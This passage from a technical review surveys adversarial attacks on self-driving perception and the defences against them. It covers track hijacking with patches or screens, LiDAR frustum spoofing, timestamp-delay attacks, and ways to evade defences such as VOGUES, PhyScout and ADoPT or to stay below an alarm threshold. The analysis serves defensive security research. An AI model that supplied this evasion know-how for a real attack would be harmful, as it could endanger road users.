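Only 8% of the false alarms came from errors in the detector or tracker. The rest came from mistakes in reconstructing parts, such as finding two sets of parts for one person. On 782 sports images, the false positive rate rose to 20.2%, often because the detector drew one box around a blurred crowd in which the pose estimator found several people. Muller and colleagues expect this to happen less often on the road, where cameras usually keep everything in focus.

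VOGUES has no clear advantage in detecting misclassification. When an attack relabelled stop signs as pedestrians, VOGUES detected it 98.48% of the time, compared with 99% for PercepGuard and 93.75% for KEMLP. Muller and colleagues recommend using VOGUES alongside such defences.

The reported speed is 23 frames per second on a laptop, but the individual steps add up to about 71 milliseconds per frame, which would allow only 14 frames per second unless some of them run in parallel.

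### The cost of moving the parts as well

An adaptive attacker has to move or suppress both the track and the parts. Muller and colleagues modelled this by minimising

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 + c\,\Big(g(x+\delta) + \sum_i \big|p'_i - p_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $\delta$ the change to it and $c$ a weight. The function $g$ measures how far the original attack is from succeeding, $p_i$ is the position of part $i$ according to the pose estimator and $p'_i$ is where the attacker wants it.

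With no limit on $\delta$, this attack always succeeds, so Muller and colleagues measured how much the image had to change. They report that adaptive attacks needed perturbations 21.9% stronger than ordinary ones when VOGUES only matched parts with boxes, and 49.9% stronger when it also checked their movement.

The abstract, however, says the perturbations must be 30 times stronger, and an increase of 49.9% would make them only 1.5 times as strong. The paper also says that adaptive attacks changed each pixel by an average of 127.27 ± 8.43 brightness levels out of 255. This is 49.9% ± 3.3% of the full range, the same figures the paper gives for the increase, so the 49.9% is probably the size of the change itself. A perturbation 30 times weaker would change each pixel by about four levels, which fits the paper's description of ordinary attacks as almost imperceptible. But the paper doesn't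 give the size of the ordinary perturbations, so the factor of 30 remains unconfirmed.

In either case, an average change of half the brightness range is easy to notice. Muller and colleagues cite a study of similar attacks in which over 97% of participants clearly saw changes of more than 32 levels.

When the attacker could alter only surfaces that a projector could reach, which excluded the sky and bright lights, the success rate on 40 simulated driving videos fell by 15 percentage points. VOGUES detected 10% of the attacks, and another 5% did not achieve the attacker's goal. An attacker with unlimited projector strength would still succeed in about 85% of cases, or 34 of the 40 videos.

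Real projectors were too weak for adaptive attacks to evade VOGUES. Muller and colleagues recorded 86 videos of these attacks, half hijacking and half misclassification, and VOGUES detected every attack that fooled the detector or tracker. In one example, the projected pattern hid the neck and much of the torso, but enough body parts remained visible to reveal the mismatch. VOGUES had detected only 94% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it, so differences between the videos probably affected the results too.

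Muller and colleagues estimate that the attack would need a projector costing $13,000 in dim light and $375,000 in daylight. The daylight estimate seems too low, because they assume that the required light is proportional to the ambient light. Their daylight case has more than a hundred times as much ambient light as their dim case, but their daylight projector is only about eight times as bright.

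These results show that VOGUES is costly to evade with a projector, but an attacker may still be able to evade it. The cost estimate doesn't apply to screens, which produce their own light. ControlLoc hijacked tracks with a 32-inch monitor even in sunlight, though nobody has reported a version that also targets VOGUES.

Muller and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, based on a theorem about KEMLP. According to this theorem, additional models make a detector more reliable if

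$$\gamma > \sqrt{\frac{4}{n+1}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how often the detector is right, $n$ is the number of additional models and $\gamma$ measures how far the models' correct results outweigh their errors. By definition, $\gamma$ is below 1, but with two additional models and a detector that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 1.75, so the condition fails. The case for VOGUES therefore depends on the experiments.

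### PhySense: size, texture and neighbours

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, present a defence that deals only with misclassification, but it uses more kinds of evidence than PercepGuard. A network first estimates a three-dimensional box for each object from the camera image. PhySense then collects four kinds of evidence:

- **Size:** how common the object's length, width and height are for each class.
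- **Texture:** patterns of light and dark in eight small regions of the object, which help to distinguish metal from clothing.
- **Behaviour:** movements such as turning or changing lanes, which a recurrent network learned from 13,857 labelled examples.
- **Interactions:** signs that two road users are reacting to each other.

An object's interactions with others can reveal its class even if the detector gets it wrong. If a patch makes the detector label a car as a person, the driver behind will still match the car's speed and keep a safe distance from it.

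PhySense combines the evidence in a conditional random field, a model that chooses the labels of all objects in a scene together. It looks for the labels $y$ with the highest total score:

$$\sum_k\Big[\sum_f P(y_k\mid f) + \sum_b p_b(k)\,w_1(y_k)\Big] + \sum_{k,j} I_{kj}\,w_2(y_k,y_j)$$

The first sum over $f$ covers the size and texture of object $k$. The sum over $b$ covers behaviours typical of the class $y_k$, and $p_b(k)$ is the probability that the object is showing behaviour $b$. $I_{kj}$ is 1 if objects $k$ and $j$ are interacting and 0 otherwise. PhySense learns the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ from examples. If the best label for an object differs from the detector's, PhySense raises an alarm and suggests its own label as a correction.

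Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on sequences from nuScenes, KITTI (another set of recorded drives) and the simulator Carla, each containing one object of interest. It detected at least 99.6% of misclassified objects in every test and suggested the correct label for at least 98.1%. The false positive rate was zero on KITTI and about 5% on the other two. Most errors were confusions between cars and trucks, which matter less because a vehicle would usually respond to both the same way.

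Removing each kind of evidence in turn and retraining the model showed how much it contributed:

| Evidence removed | Labels corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Interactions | 88.6% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Behaviour | 83.3% |
| Size | 70.2% |

Size mattered most, which supports the idea that PercepGuard lacks useful information when it uses only an object's image box. Yu and colleagues also tested PercepGuard and found a detection rate of 95.9% but a false positive rate of 23.3%. They attribute many of the errors to missing frames. If the detector loses a cyclist for a few frames, the box seems to jump, and PercepGuard may treat the jump as movement at a car's speed.

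PhySense took an average of 37 milliseconds per input on a server with a powerful graphics card. Yu and colleagues also tested it on recordings from a Tesla Model 3, with attacks using printed patches, screens and a projector. PhySense was slightly less accurate on these recordings than on the datasets because passing road users sometimes hid the target. The screen and projector attacks often failed outdoors in daylight, so those tests took place in garages or on roads in the evening.

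The adaptive attacks rarely succeeded. When the attacker disrupted the texture and behaviour analysis, 12% of the attack patterns evaded PhySense on at least one sequence. The figure was 7% when the attacker optimised the patterns against PhySense's final output. A third attack targeted the labels that PhySense carries over from earlier frames, but it never succeeded.

These attacks were probably weaker than they could have been. Gradients would show an attacker how to change each pixel, but some of PhySense's steps have no usable gradients, so Yu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that tried many patterns and kept the best. They acknowledge that the attack on the final output might do better with more time and computing power. An attacker could also replace the steps that lack usable gradients with approximations that have them, which is a common way to attack such defences.

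### PhyScout: following points in the image

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) runs its check without a neural network, by finding distinctive points in the image, usually at corners and edges, and following them from frame to frame. It works out their three-dimensional positions from several views, predicts where they should appear next and measures the error between the predicted and actual points.

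A point at horizontal distance $X$ from the camera's axis and distance $Z$ ahead appears in the image at

$$u = f_x\frac{X}{Z} + c_x$$

where $f_x$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $c_x$ the image centre. As the vehicle approaches, the point moves outwards, and it moves faster if it is close. Suppose an attack creates a phantom obstacle 10 m ahead, but the points in its box belong to a kerb 40 m away. If a point is 50 pixels from the centre and the vehicle advances 1 m, the point should move 5.6 pixels outwards according to the false distance. It actually moves only 1.3 pixels, which reveals the contradiction.

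PhyScout has a different rule for each type of attack:

| Attack | Condition for an alarm |
|---|---|
| False jump in the ego vehicle's position | The reported position jumps but the points barely move |
| Gradual drift in the ego vehicle's position | The points don't fit the reported movement |
| Phantom obstacle | The points in its box don't fit its reported distance |
| Hidden obstacle | The box disappears but the object's points are still there |
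| Misclassification | The class changes but the object's points stay the same |

The rule for hidden obstacles can distinguish an attack from an ordinary occlusion. If a lorry passes in front of a car, the lorry's points replace the car's and the error rises, but if a patch hides the car from the detector, the car's points remain and the error stays low. Both this rule and the one for misclassification rely on a change, so if an attack hides or mislabels an object from the moment it comes into view, there is no earlier box or class to compare.

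PhyScout detected all five attacks in a driving simulation with Baidu Apollo. Xu and colleagues carried out the attacks by changing Apollo's internal messages, such as relabelling a car "bird". They chose the thresholds after observing each attack in five scenarios and report no detection rate for a large separate test. In a physical trial, a small robot drove towards printed stop signs at 1 m/s. PhyScout detected all the manipulated signs and raised no false alarms on normal ones, but the trial consisted of only a few indoor runs.

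The speed results are more convincing. PhyScout needed 55 to 75 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while false sensor data took 208 milliseconds to pass through Apollo and affect the controls. An alarm could therefore arrive before the vehicle acted on the false data. PhyScout used about 8% of the processor's capacity while the car was moving.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could disturb the points. In one frame from a stationary vehicle, they had to move more than 62% of the points to cause a false alarm. In another test, optimised patches up to 96 pixels wide barely changed the error. For the largest patches, however, the printed mean error (4.69) exceeds the maximum (4.51), so one of these figures must be wrong.

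These tests don't cover the most obvious ways to evade PhyScout. To hide a car without triggering an alarm, the attacker has to raise the error only for the points inside that car's box, which is much easier than disturbing most of the image. A patch or screen on the car might cover many of those points. To create a phantom obstacle, the attacker would have to lower the error, which Xu and colleagues did not test. They also exclude large changes to the image from their threat model, arguing that people would notice them.

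### Which evidence would expose the hijacked car?

The table compares the evidence that each defence adds to the track. It also includes VisionGuard, which uses the ego vehicle's own motion.

| Defence | Additional evidence | Likely response to a car's track shifted by a lane | Tested on hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOGUES | Positions of visible parts | Alarm, because the parts stay with the car | Yes |
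| PhySense | Size, texture and interactions | Uncertain | No |
| PhyScout | Distinctive points in the image | Probably no alarm under the current rules | No |
| VisionGuard | The ego vehicle's own motion | No alarm unless the false track affects driving | No |

PhySense might flag the shifted box because it contains road surface instead of a car. But it can only label the box "car", "truck", "bus", "bicycle" or "pedestrian", and has no label for an empty box. If the box keeps its size and appears to change lanes normally, "car" may still have the highest score.

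PhyScout collects evidence that could reveal a hijacked track, since the points on the real car don't move with the track. But its rule for hidden obstacles applies only when a box disappears, and hijacking moves the box. A designer could add a rule that compares each box's movement with that of the points it originally contained.

VisionGuard predicts the vehicle's motion from GPS and motion sensors and raises an alarm if the actual motion keeps deviating from the prediction. Han and colleagues rely on the fact that a printed attack rarely works from every distance and angle, so its effect on driving tends to be erratic. A hijacked track may not show this pattern, because it keeps its false velocity after only two or three fooled frames. Han and colleagues limit their study to stationary attacks, which excludes a monitor on the back of a moving car.

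The other three defences use parts, textures and points, which all come from the camera. A screen covering the back of a car could therefore alter this evidence as well as the detector's output, although the car's overall size would be harder to disguise.

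## How much protection does a second sensor add?

Data from a LiDAR or radar can contradict a false camera track. For example, a screen on the back of a car can fool a camera, but it can't change how long a laser pulse takes to travel to the car and back. The second sensor helps only if it measures what the attacker falsified and the system compares the two sensors' data before combining them. Some attacks fool both sensors at once.

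### What each sensor can contradict

A single camera image shows an object's direction and appearance but not its distance. LiDAR measures the position of many individual points on the object. Radar measures the object's distance, direction and speed. It works well in fog and rain but has a lower angular resolution than cameras or LiDAR, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars.

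| Sensor | Strengths | Weaknesses | False data it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Direction, class, texture | Distance | A LiDAR phantom where the image shows an empty road |
| LiDAR | Position and shape | Colour and texture | A camera track shifted sideways or to the wrong distance |
| Radar | Distance and radial speed | Fine differences in direction | A track that falsely approaches or recedes |

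Radial speed is the part of an object's velocity that points along the line of sight. Radar obtains it directly from the change in frequency of the returning wave, so it doesn't have to compare positions over time. For an object $x$ metres ahead and $y$ metres to the side, with relative velocity $(v_x, v_y)$, the radial speed is

$$v_r = \frac{x\,v_x + y\,v_y}{\sqrt{x^2+y^2}}$$

Suppose a car 30 m ahead keeps pace with the ego vehicle, so the radar measures a radial speed of zero. If an attacker makes the camera track recede at 4.5 m/s, the difference is easy to notice because the velocity estimate of the earlier example filter has a standard deviation of about 1.1 m/s.

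Now suppose the track moves sideways at 4.5 m/s, as it did at the end of the nine-frame drift. While the track is still straight ahead, $y$ is zero, so its implied radial speed is also zero, which matches the radar measurement. When the track reaches the next lane, 3.5 m to the side, its implied radial speed is still only 0.5 m/s, well within the filter's uncertainty. Radial speed is therefore little help in detecting the sideways shifts that most hijacking attacks aim for.

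The radar's direction measurement is more useful for detecting sideways shifts, but a 3.5 m shift corresponds to an angle of 6.7° at 30 m and only 2° at 100 m. LiDAR is better than radar for detecting these shifts, especially at a distance.

### Comparing tracks before combining them

Fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. The simplest version averages the positions the sensors report, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. Suppose a camera track and a LiDAR track each have a standard deviation of 0.25 m, and an attacker has moved the camera track 3.5 m to the left. The fused track is then 1.75 m off, halfway to the next lane. Its calculated standard deviation is only 0.18 m, so the planning software receives a wrong position with a lower stated uncertainty than either sensor's track had.

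A cross-check keeps the two tracks separate and first tests whether they agree:

$$D^2 = (\hat{x}_1-\hat{x}_2)^T\,(P_1+P_2)^{-1}\,(\hat{x}_1-\hat{x}_2)$$

This is the same kind of distance that a statistical gate uses, but it compares two estimated positions. With the 99% threshold of 9.21 for two coordinates, the system raises an alarm if the tracks are more than 1.07 m apart.

The second sensor's track stays with the real car, as the visible parts do in VOGUES. In the slow attack with steps of 0.25 m, the camera track exceeds the limit after six frames, long before it leaves the lane. An attacker who controls only the camera can still shift the track by about a metre, but shifting it further triggers an alarm.

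The formula assumes that the errors of the two tracks are independent. If both filters assume constant velocity, both tracks err in the same direction when a car brakes, so they usually differ by less than the formula predicts. This reduces false alarms but makes the check slightly less sensitive. The check also has to account for when a sensor can't detect an object, or it would flag cars in fog as attacks.

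Some neural networks merge image features with LiDAR or radar features before they detect any objects, so they have no separate tracks to compare. Late fusion detects objects with each sensor first and then matches the results, which makes a cross-check easier to add.

An intact second sensor does not guarantee a safe fused result. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera–radar networks on nuScenes, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. They disturbed one sensor at a time, using eight methods for the camera and three for the radar. The camera methods included the kind of blur that sound can cause by shaking the stabiliser.

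Moderate camera disturbances severely reduced accuracy even though the radar data were correct, because the networks failed to switch to the reliable sensor. Radar disturbances had much smaller effects. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the networks' heavy reliance on detailed camera features and to the filtering they apply to the sparse radar points. They recommend adding consistency checks between the two sensors. The attacks were designed only to make perception worse and did not target a particular track, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could hijack one.

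### When the sensors disagree

When two sensors disagree, the system can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. If the camera track moves into the next lane while the LiDAR track stays in the ego vehicle's lane, a patch may have shifted the camera track or a laser may have falsified the LiDAR track. The system can warn the planning software, but it needs other evidence to choose between the tracks.

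With three sensors, the tracker can take the median of their position estimates. Suppose an attacker makes the camera place a car 3.5 m to the left, while LiDAR places it at 0.1 m and radar at 0.4 m. The median is 0.4 m, and a larger false value wouldn't change it. As long as the attacker falsifies only one value, the median stays within the range of the two genuine ones.

Majority voting works only if all three sensors measure the same quantity for the same object at the same time, and often they don't. Radar can't reliably distinguish a person from a cyclist. A camera can estimate distance from the size of an object's bounding box, but an adversarial patch can change that size. Only LiDAR and radar measure distance directly, and a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two sensors.

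The protection also depends on the attacker being unable to deceive most of the sensors. Separate attacks on each sensor are hard to coordinate but sometimes succeed, as tests of PercepGuard with three falsified sensors showed. A single cause that affects several sensors is more worrying because it needs no coordination.

### One object that deceives both sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, built a traffic cone designed to evade both sensors' detectors. They started with a computer model of an ordinary cone. Their software repeatedly calculated how the cone would look to a camera and which points a LiDAR would record, then changed the shape slightly to make both detectors less likely to find it. The finished cone looks slightly worn or broken.

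The attacker needed full knowledge of the detectors. The tests on recorded KITTI scenes used three types of object, with 100 scenes for each. More than 91% of attacks hid the object from both sensors. Some altered objects also worked on other detectors, with an average success rate of about 75%. The next table gives the results of the physical and simulated driving tests.

| Test | Normal object | Altered object |
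|---|---|---|
| Real vehicle, LiDAR only, 75 cm cube | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Miniature road, camera and LiDAR, traffic cone | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Detected at 2 of 20 positions |
| Simulator with Baidu Apollo at 30 km/h, traffic cone | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

In the simulator, both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame. A cross-check would have found no disagreement, because neither sensor had a track. The physical evidence is weaker because Cao and colleagues lost access to their test vehicle and had to test both sensors together on a printed-paper road at about one-seventh scale.

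These results apply to the detectors in Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving platform, as they were in 2021. Simple defences helped only partly, with smoothing the sensor data reducing the attack's success rate to 66% and retraining the camera detector with altered objects reducing it to 69%. Cao and colleagues thought radar might make the attack harder but would not necessarily stop it, because an object's shape also affects its radar echo. Khan and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues have since deceived camera, LiDAR and radar together with adversarial objects.

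The cone still reflects laser pulses, so its points appear in the LiDAR data even though the detector misses the cone. A separate check that treats any solid cluster of points in the lane as an obstacle, whatever its class, might prevent the collision, but it would also react to harmless objects such as large pieces of cardboard.

### False points along the camera's line of sight

An attacker can also make the sensors agree by falsifying only one of them. A LiDAR spoofer records the sensor's laser pulses and sends pulses back with a chosen delay, which creates points where there is no object. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first placed these points without regard for the camera image. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four camera–LiDAR networks.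 The fourth remained vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

They then placed the false points in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight. The image shows a car in that direction, so it can't reveal that the LiDAR points are at the wrong distance. They called this the frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that a bounding box in the image covers.

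Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million cases on KITTI. In every network tested, the attack could create a false object for nearly 100% of target cars 15 to 40 m away. A car counted as vulnerable if at least one combination of distance and number of points worked, so this figure is not the success rate of a single attempt. The attacker didn't have to know the network or reproduce the shape of a car, and a few dozen randomly scattered points were often enough.

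They also tested whether the false detections could influence a Kalman filter with a 99% gate. In one scene, they injected ten groups of points over two seconds, moving towards the ego vehicle. The detector found eight of them, the gate accepted all eight, and the resulting track predicted a collision about a second later. In another scene, five groups of points made the track of a car ahead accelerate away, although the real car was keeping pace. An adaptive cruise control could respond by speeding up towards the real car. These two examples show that the attack can pass the gate, but not how often it does.

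A defence called LIFE compares camera and LiDAR data, but mainly in the flat camera view, where the false points are in the right place. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that LIFE would miss the attack, though they did not test it. Radar measures radial speed, which the camera does not. In the cruise-control example, radar would report a radial speed of zero for the real car while the false track receded. The tests included no radar, so this is a prediction.

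The physical demonstration was also limited because the spoofer and the LiDAR both stood still, while the target car either stood between them or moved. A real attack would have to keep the laser on the sensor of a moving vehicle.

### Old data with new timestamps

Fusion also depends on timing, because a camera image and a LiDAR scan can be combined correctly only if they show the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) presents DejaVu, an attack that sends genuine but old sensor data with a current timestamp. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, for instance through a diagnostic port or a flaw in the entertainment system.

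The effect of delaying one sensor depends on the task. In MVXNet, a network that detects objects from LiDAR and camera data, delaying the LiDAR by one frame reduced the accuracy for cars from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100. Delaying the camera by up to five frames made almost no difference. For the tracker MMF-JDT, tested on KITTI, camera delays reduced accuracy more than LiDAR delays did. The table gives its tracking accuracy for cars, which starts at 100 and falls with every missed car, false track or identity switch.

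| Camera delay | LiDAR delay | Tracking accuracy | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 82.1 | 10 |
| 1 frame | None | 72.4 | 33 |
| 3 frames | None | 22.1 | 78 |
| None | 3 frames | 81.3 | 13 |
| 5 frames | 5 frames | 80.9 | 10 |
| Random, up to 5 frames | Random, up to 5 frames | 32.4 | 77 |

The nearly unchanged score in the fifth row probably isn't reassuring, because it suggests that the score doesn't fully count the five-frame delay as an error. KITTI has about ten frames per second, so the delay lasts half a second. In that time, a car closing at 15 m/s comes 7.5 m nearer than its track indicates.

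Comparing separate camera and LiDAR tracks should expose many delays that affect only one sensor. If the camera is 0.3 seconds late, its track of a car crossing at 10 m/s will be 3 m from the LiDAR track, well above the 1.07 m limit in the earlier example. If both sensors are equally late, the tracks agree and the check does not detect the delay. The system then needs an independent clock, or it can test whether the surroundings move as the ego vehicle's speed and turning would predict.

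Another version of *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a detector that learns how similar the features from different sensors normally are over three consecutive messages. The paper reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an attacked sample looks more suspicious to the detector than a normal one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes for constant delays, but only 0.92 and 0.88 for random delays. These values don't give the false positive rate at any particular alarm threshold.

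Shahriar and colleagues also ran DejaVu on a network of three Raspberry Pi computers and in a driving simulation with Autoware. In the simulation, the delayed LiDAR data caused a head-on collision with a lorry in one scene and needless braking in another. They did not test DejaVu on a real vehicle. The most direct remedy they suggest is to protect timestamps cryptographically, but this wouldn't help if the attacker controls the device that signs them.

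### Checking LiDAR against its own past

A system without a trustworthy second sensor can compare new LiDAR data with earlier scans. A suddenly injected fake car is missing from those earlier scans, where a real one would usually appear. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) presented an early version of this idea, 3D-TC2, which compares detected boxes with predicted movement. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses the individual LiDAR points instead, because detectors often draw poor boxes around small or distant objects.

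ADoPT takes the last ten scans, which cover one second, and estimates how each point is moving. It favours estimates in which neighbouring points move together, as points on a solid object do. It then moves the old points to their predicted current positions and adds the new scan. It groups nearby points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains any of these predicted points. The remaining clusters contain only new points and may be fake. If enough remain, ADoPT raises an alarm.

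Cho and colleagues tested this on nuScenes scans with simulated false points, up to 200 in dense attacks and up to 64 in sparse ones. Both rates in the table are per scan. CARLO is a defence that checks for laser pulses that seem to pass through a detected object. The 3D-TC2 results are for the version that uses the PointPillars detector.

| Defence | Dense car | Dense cyclist | Dense pedestrian | False positive rate, dense | Sparse car | False positive rate, sparse |
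|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 47.2% | 54.4% | 47.9% |
| 3D-TC2 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 20.7% | 53.5% | 16.6% |
| ADoPT | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 4.5% | 85.4% | 9.3% |

ADoPT's main advantage is with pedestrians and sparse attacks. CARLO did barely better than guessing. But at ten scans per second, even a false positive rate of 4.5% means about 27 false alarms a minute, and 9.3% means about 56.

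The results may also be slightly optimistic. Cho's *Towards Attack-Resilient and Robust Perception Systems* reports that ADoPT required a cluster to contain at least 17 points for dense attacks and 9 for sparse ones. In real driving, the type of attack isn't known in advance, so the threshold couldn't be matched to it. Cho also chose the settings that came closest to detecting every attack with no false alarms, and the rates given for those settings are the same as the test results.

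Processing time is another problem. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds per scan, or 0.7 seconds with fewer points and somewhat lower accuracy. A vehicle at 108 km/h travels 63 m in 2.1 seconds and 21 m in 0.7 seconds.

The tests covered objects injected into a single scan. If the attacker repeats the injection and ADoPT misses the first one, the false points become part of the history and make the next injection look consistent with it. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting suspicious points immediately, but a false alarm could then delete the points from a real pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van.

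ADoPT also tends to miss false points next to a real object, because both end up in the same cluster. Cho and colleagues consider this harmless, since the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. However, they did not test an attack that starts the false points at a real car and moves them away a little in each scan, as in the frustum attack. Each new cluster might then overlap the points predicted from the previous one.

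### Trust across several vehicles

Other vehicles and roadside sensors observe the same scene from different positions, so a laser aimed at one LiDAR doesn't normally spoof the others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, compare a vehicle's scan with those of its neighbours to find false obstacles and recover hidden ones. They assume that an attacker can typically spoof only one vehicle at a time, which is more plausible for laser attacks than for false messages from a hacked vehicle.

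*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) allows for several compromised participants, which may include the ego vehicle. Each participant sends its position, its tracks and the area it can see to a central computer, which estimates how far to trust each participant and each track.

The visible area matters because a missing track isn't always suspicious. When a roadside sensor reports a pedestrian that a car doesn't, the car loses no trust if a lorry blocks its view of that spot. If the car has a clear view, the disagreement lowers trust in either the car or the roadside sensor. MATE estimates the visible area by following each LiDAR beam to the first object it hits.

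In simplified form, the computer could keep two totals for each participant, $a$ for agreement and $b$ for contradictions, and calculate trust as

$$\tau = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Both totals start at 1, so trust starts at 0.5. If each observation counts for half a point, ten contradictions reduce it to 0.14. But the same ten contradictions would reduce trust only to 0.89 for a participant with a long honest record and $a = 51$, so an attacker could build up trust before lying. MATE therefore allows trust to change over time. The central computer gives less weight to distrusted participants when it combines the tracks, and it flags or removes distrusted tracks.

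In Carla simulations, trust-weighted fusion removed 94% of the tracking error that the attacks added. This error includes wrong positions as well as missing or false objects. MATE identified compromised participants with nearly 90% accuracy, but that figure doesn't show how many of the mistakes were honest participants flagged as compromised.

The method still needs enough honest observers. If most participants who can see a place report the same false car, the honest ones will appear to be wrong. A compromised participant could also claim that it can't see the spot where a real pedestrian is, and it would then lose no trust for failing to report the pedestrian. If no other participant has a clear view of that spot, the central computer can't check the claim.

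## Can the error of an attacked track be bounded by proof?

It is possible to prove a limit on how far an attack can shift a track over a few frames, but in an ordinary constant-velocity tracker that limit grows with every frame the attacker controls. A limit that doesn't keep growing requires something the attacker can't falsify, such as regular genuine detections that the tracker is certain to match to the right object. Nobody seems to have published a tracker with such a limit against attacks on cameras or LiDAR. The closest attempt is a 2022 defence for Kalman filters, which reduces errors in tests but has no proven limit in metres.

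### What a certificate has to state

A certified bound is a proven limit on error for every attack within a stated threat model, including attacks nobody has tried. Interpreting it requires knowing what the attacker can do, which error the bound limits, how long the bound holds, and whether it always holds or only with a certain probability.

A complete certificate could state, for example, that an attacker who replaces one car's detection in each frame, within a fixed distance of the prediction, can shift the car's tracked position by at most 0.9 m in five frames. A claim that a tracker is "certifiably robust" does not specify the attack, the error bound or the number of frames. The theoretical argument for VOGUES concerns how often a detector is right and does not bound position error, so it is not a certificate of this kind.

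### A bound for a fixed number of frames

Imagine running the same Kalman filter twice on the same scene, once with the attack and once without. In each run, the new estimate is the motion model $F$ applied to the previous estimate, plus the gain $K$ times the innovation. Subtracting one run from the other gives

$$s_k = F\,s_{k-1} + K\,v_k$$

where $s_k$ is the shift in position and velocity that the attack has caused by frame $k$, and $v_k$ is the change in the innovation. The gain is the same in both runs as long as the tracker accepts a detection in every frame, because it depends on the noise settings and not on the measured values.

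If the attack starts at frame 1, the total shift after $n$ frames is

$$s_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} F^{\,n-j}K\,v_j$$

With a constant-velocity model, a position gain $a$ and a velocity gain $b$, each $v_j$ contributes $\big(a + (n-j)b\big)v_j$ to the position. If no $v_j$ is larger than $c$, the position shift is therefore at most

$$c\left(n\,a + b\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right)$$

This is the earlier drift formula, but here it is an upper limit, so no other sequence of false detections within $c$ can shift the track further.

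How useful the limit is depends on how much error a vehicle can tolerate. *A Certifiable Security Patch for Object Tracking in Self-Driving Systems* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses 0.895 m as the shift that makes a car on a local road appear to leave it. The table applies this figure to the earlier example filter ($a = 0.5$, $b = 0.1$, 10 frames per second).

| Limit $c$ on each innovation | Frames with a guaranteed shift below 0.895 m | Largest shift after one second | Hardest braking the filter can follow |
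|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m (the 99% gate) | 1 | 14.3 m | 15 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 2 | 4.8 m | 5 m/s² |
| 0.25 m | 5 | 2.4 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 0.1 m | 9 | 0.95 m | 1 m/s² |

Even the strictest limit protects the track for less than a second, and it makes the filter too slow to follow ordinary braking.

The table also assumes that the genuine detections would have matched the predictions exactly. With noise, the genuine innovation could be $c$ in one direction and the false one $c$ in the other, so a strict certificate has to double every shift.

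The certificate must also cover frames in which the attacker hides the car. After five false detections with $c = 0.25$ m, the track has a false velocity of 1.25 m/s. If the attacker then hides the car for two seconds, the shift grows from 0.9 m to 3.4 m without any further false detections.

### Why the bound grows without limit

The error stays bounded under a constant push only if the motion model shrinks old errors. A constant-velocity model doesn't shrink them, because a car that is a metre further left and moving the same way is just as plausible under the model. Both eigenvalues of its transition matrix $F$ are 1, and the position error keeps growing as long as there is a velocity error.

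*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) generalizes this result by showing that small, steady changes in the innovation can add up to an arbitrarily large error when the model has an eigenvalue of 1. The error grows linearly with time in the simplest case, and as the $d$-th power of time if the eigenvalue belongs to a chain of $d$ linked states. Position and velocity form a chain of two, which explains the quadratic growth. Hallyburton and colleagues used a tracker that also estimates acceleration, so its error can grow with the cube of time.

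A speed limit on the track removes the quadratic growth but still allows the position to drift at that speed. A road map could limit the sideways shift, because a car can't drive through buildings, but it would hardly limit a shift along the road.

Genuine detections do shrink the error. If the tracker matches the real car to its track again, the shift follows

$$s_k = (I - KH)F\,s_{k-1}$$

and in the example filter it eventually shrinks by about 30% per frame.

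### Attacks that stay below an alarm

Control engineers have studied the same recursion in systems with a chi-square alarm. This alarm uses the same statistic as the 99% gate, but it warns an operator instead of rejecting the measurement.

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, calculate which errors an attacker can cause without changing the alarm rate at all. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.) They assume the attacker knows the whole system and can falsify every sensor. The attack has to imitate the usual false alarms, because their absence would be conspicuous. By their account, an earlier analysis by Mo and Sinopoli (2016) let the alarm rate change slightly.

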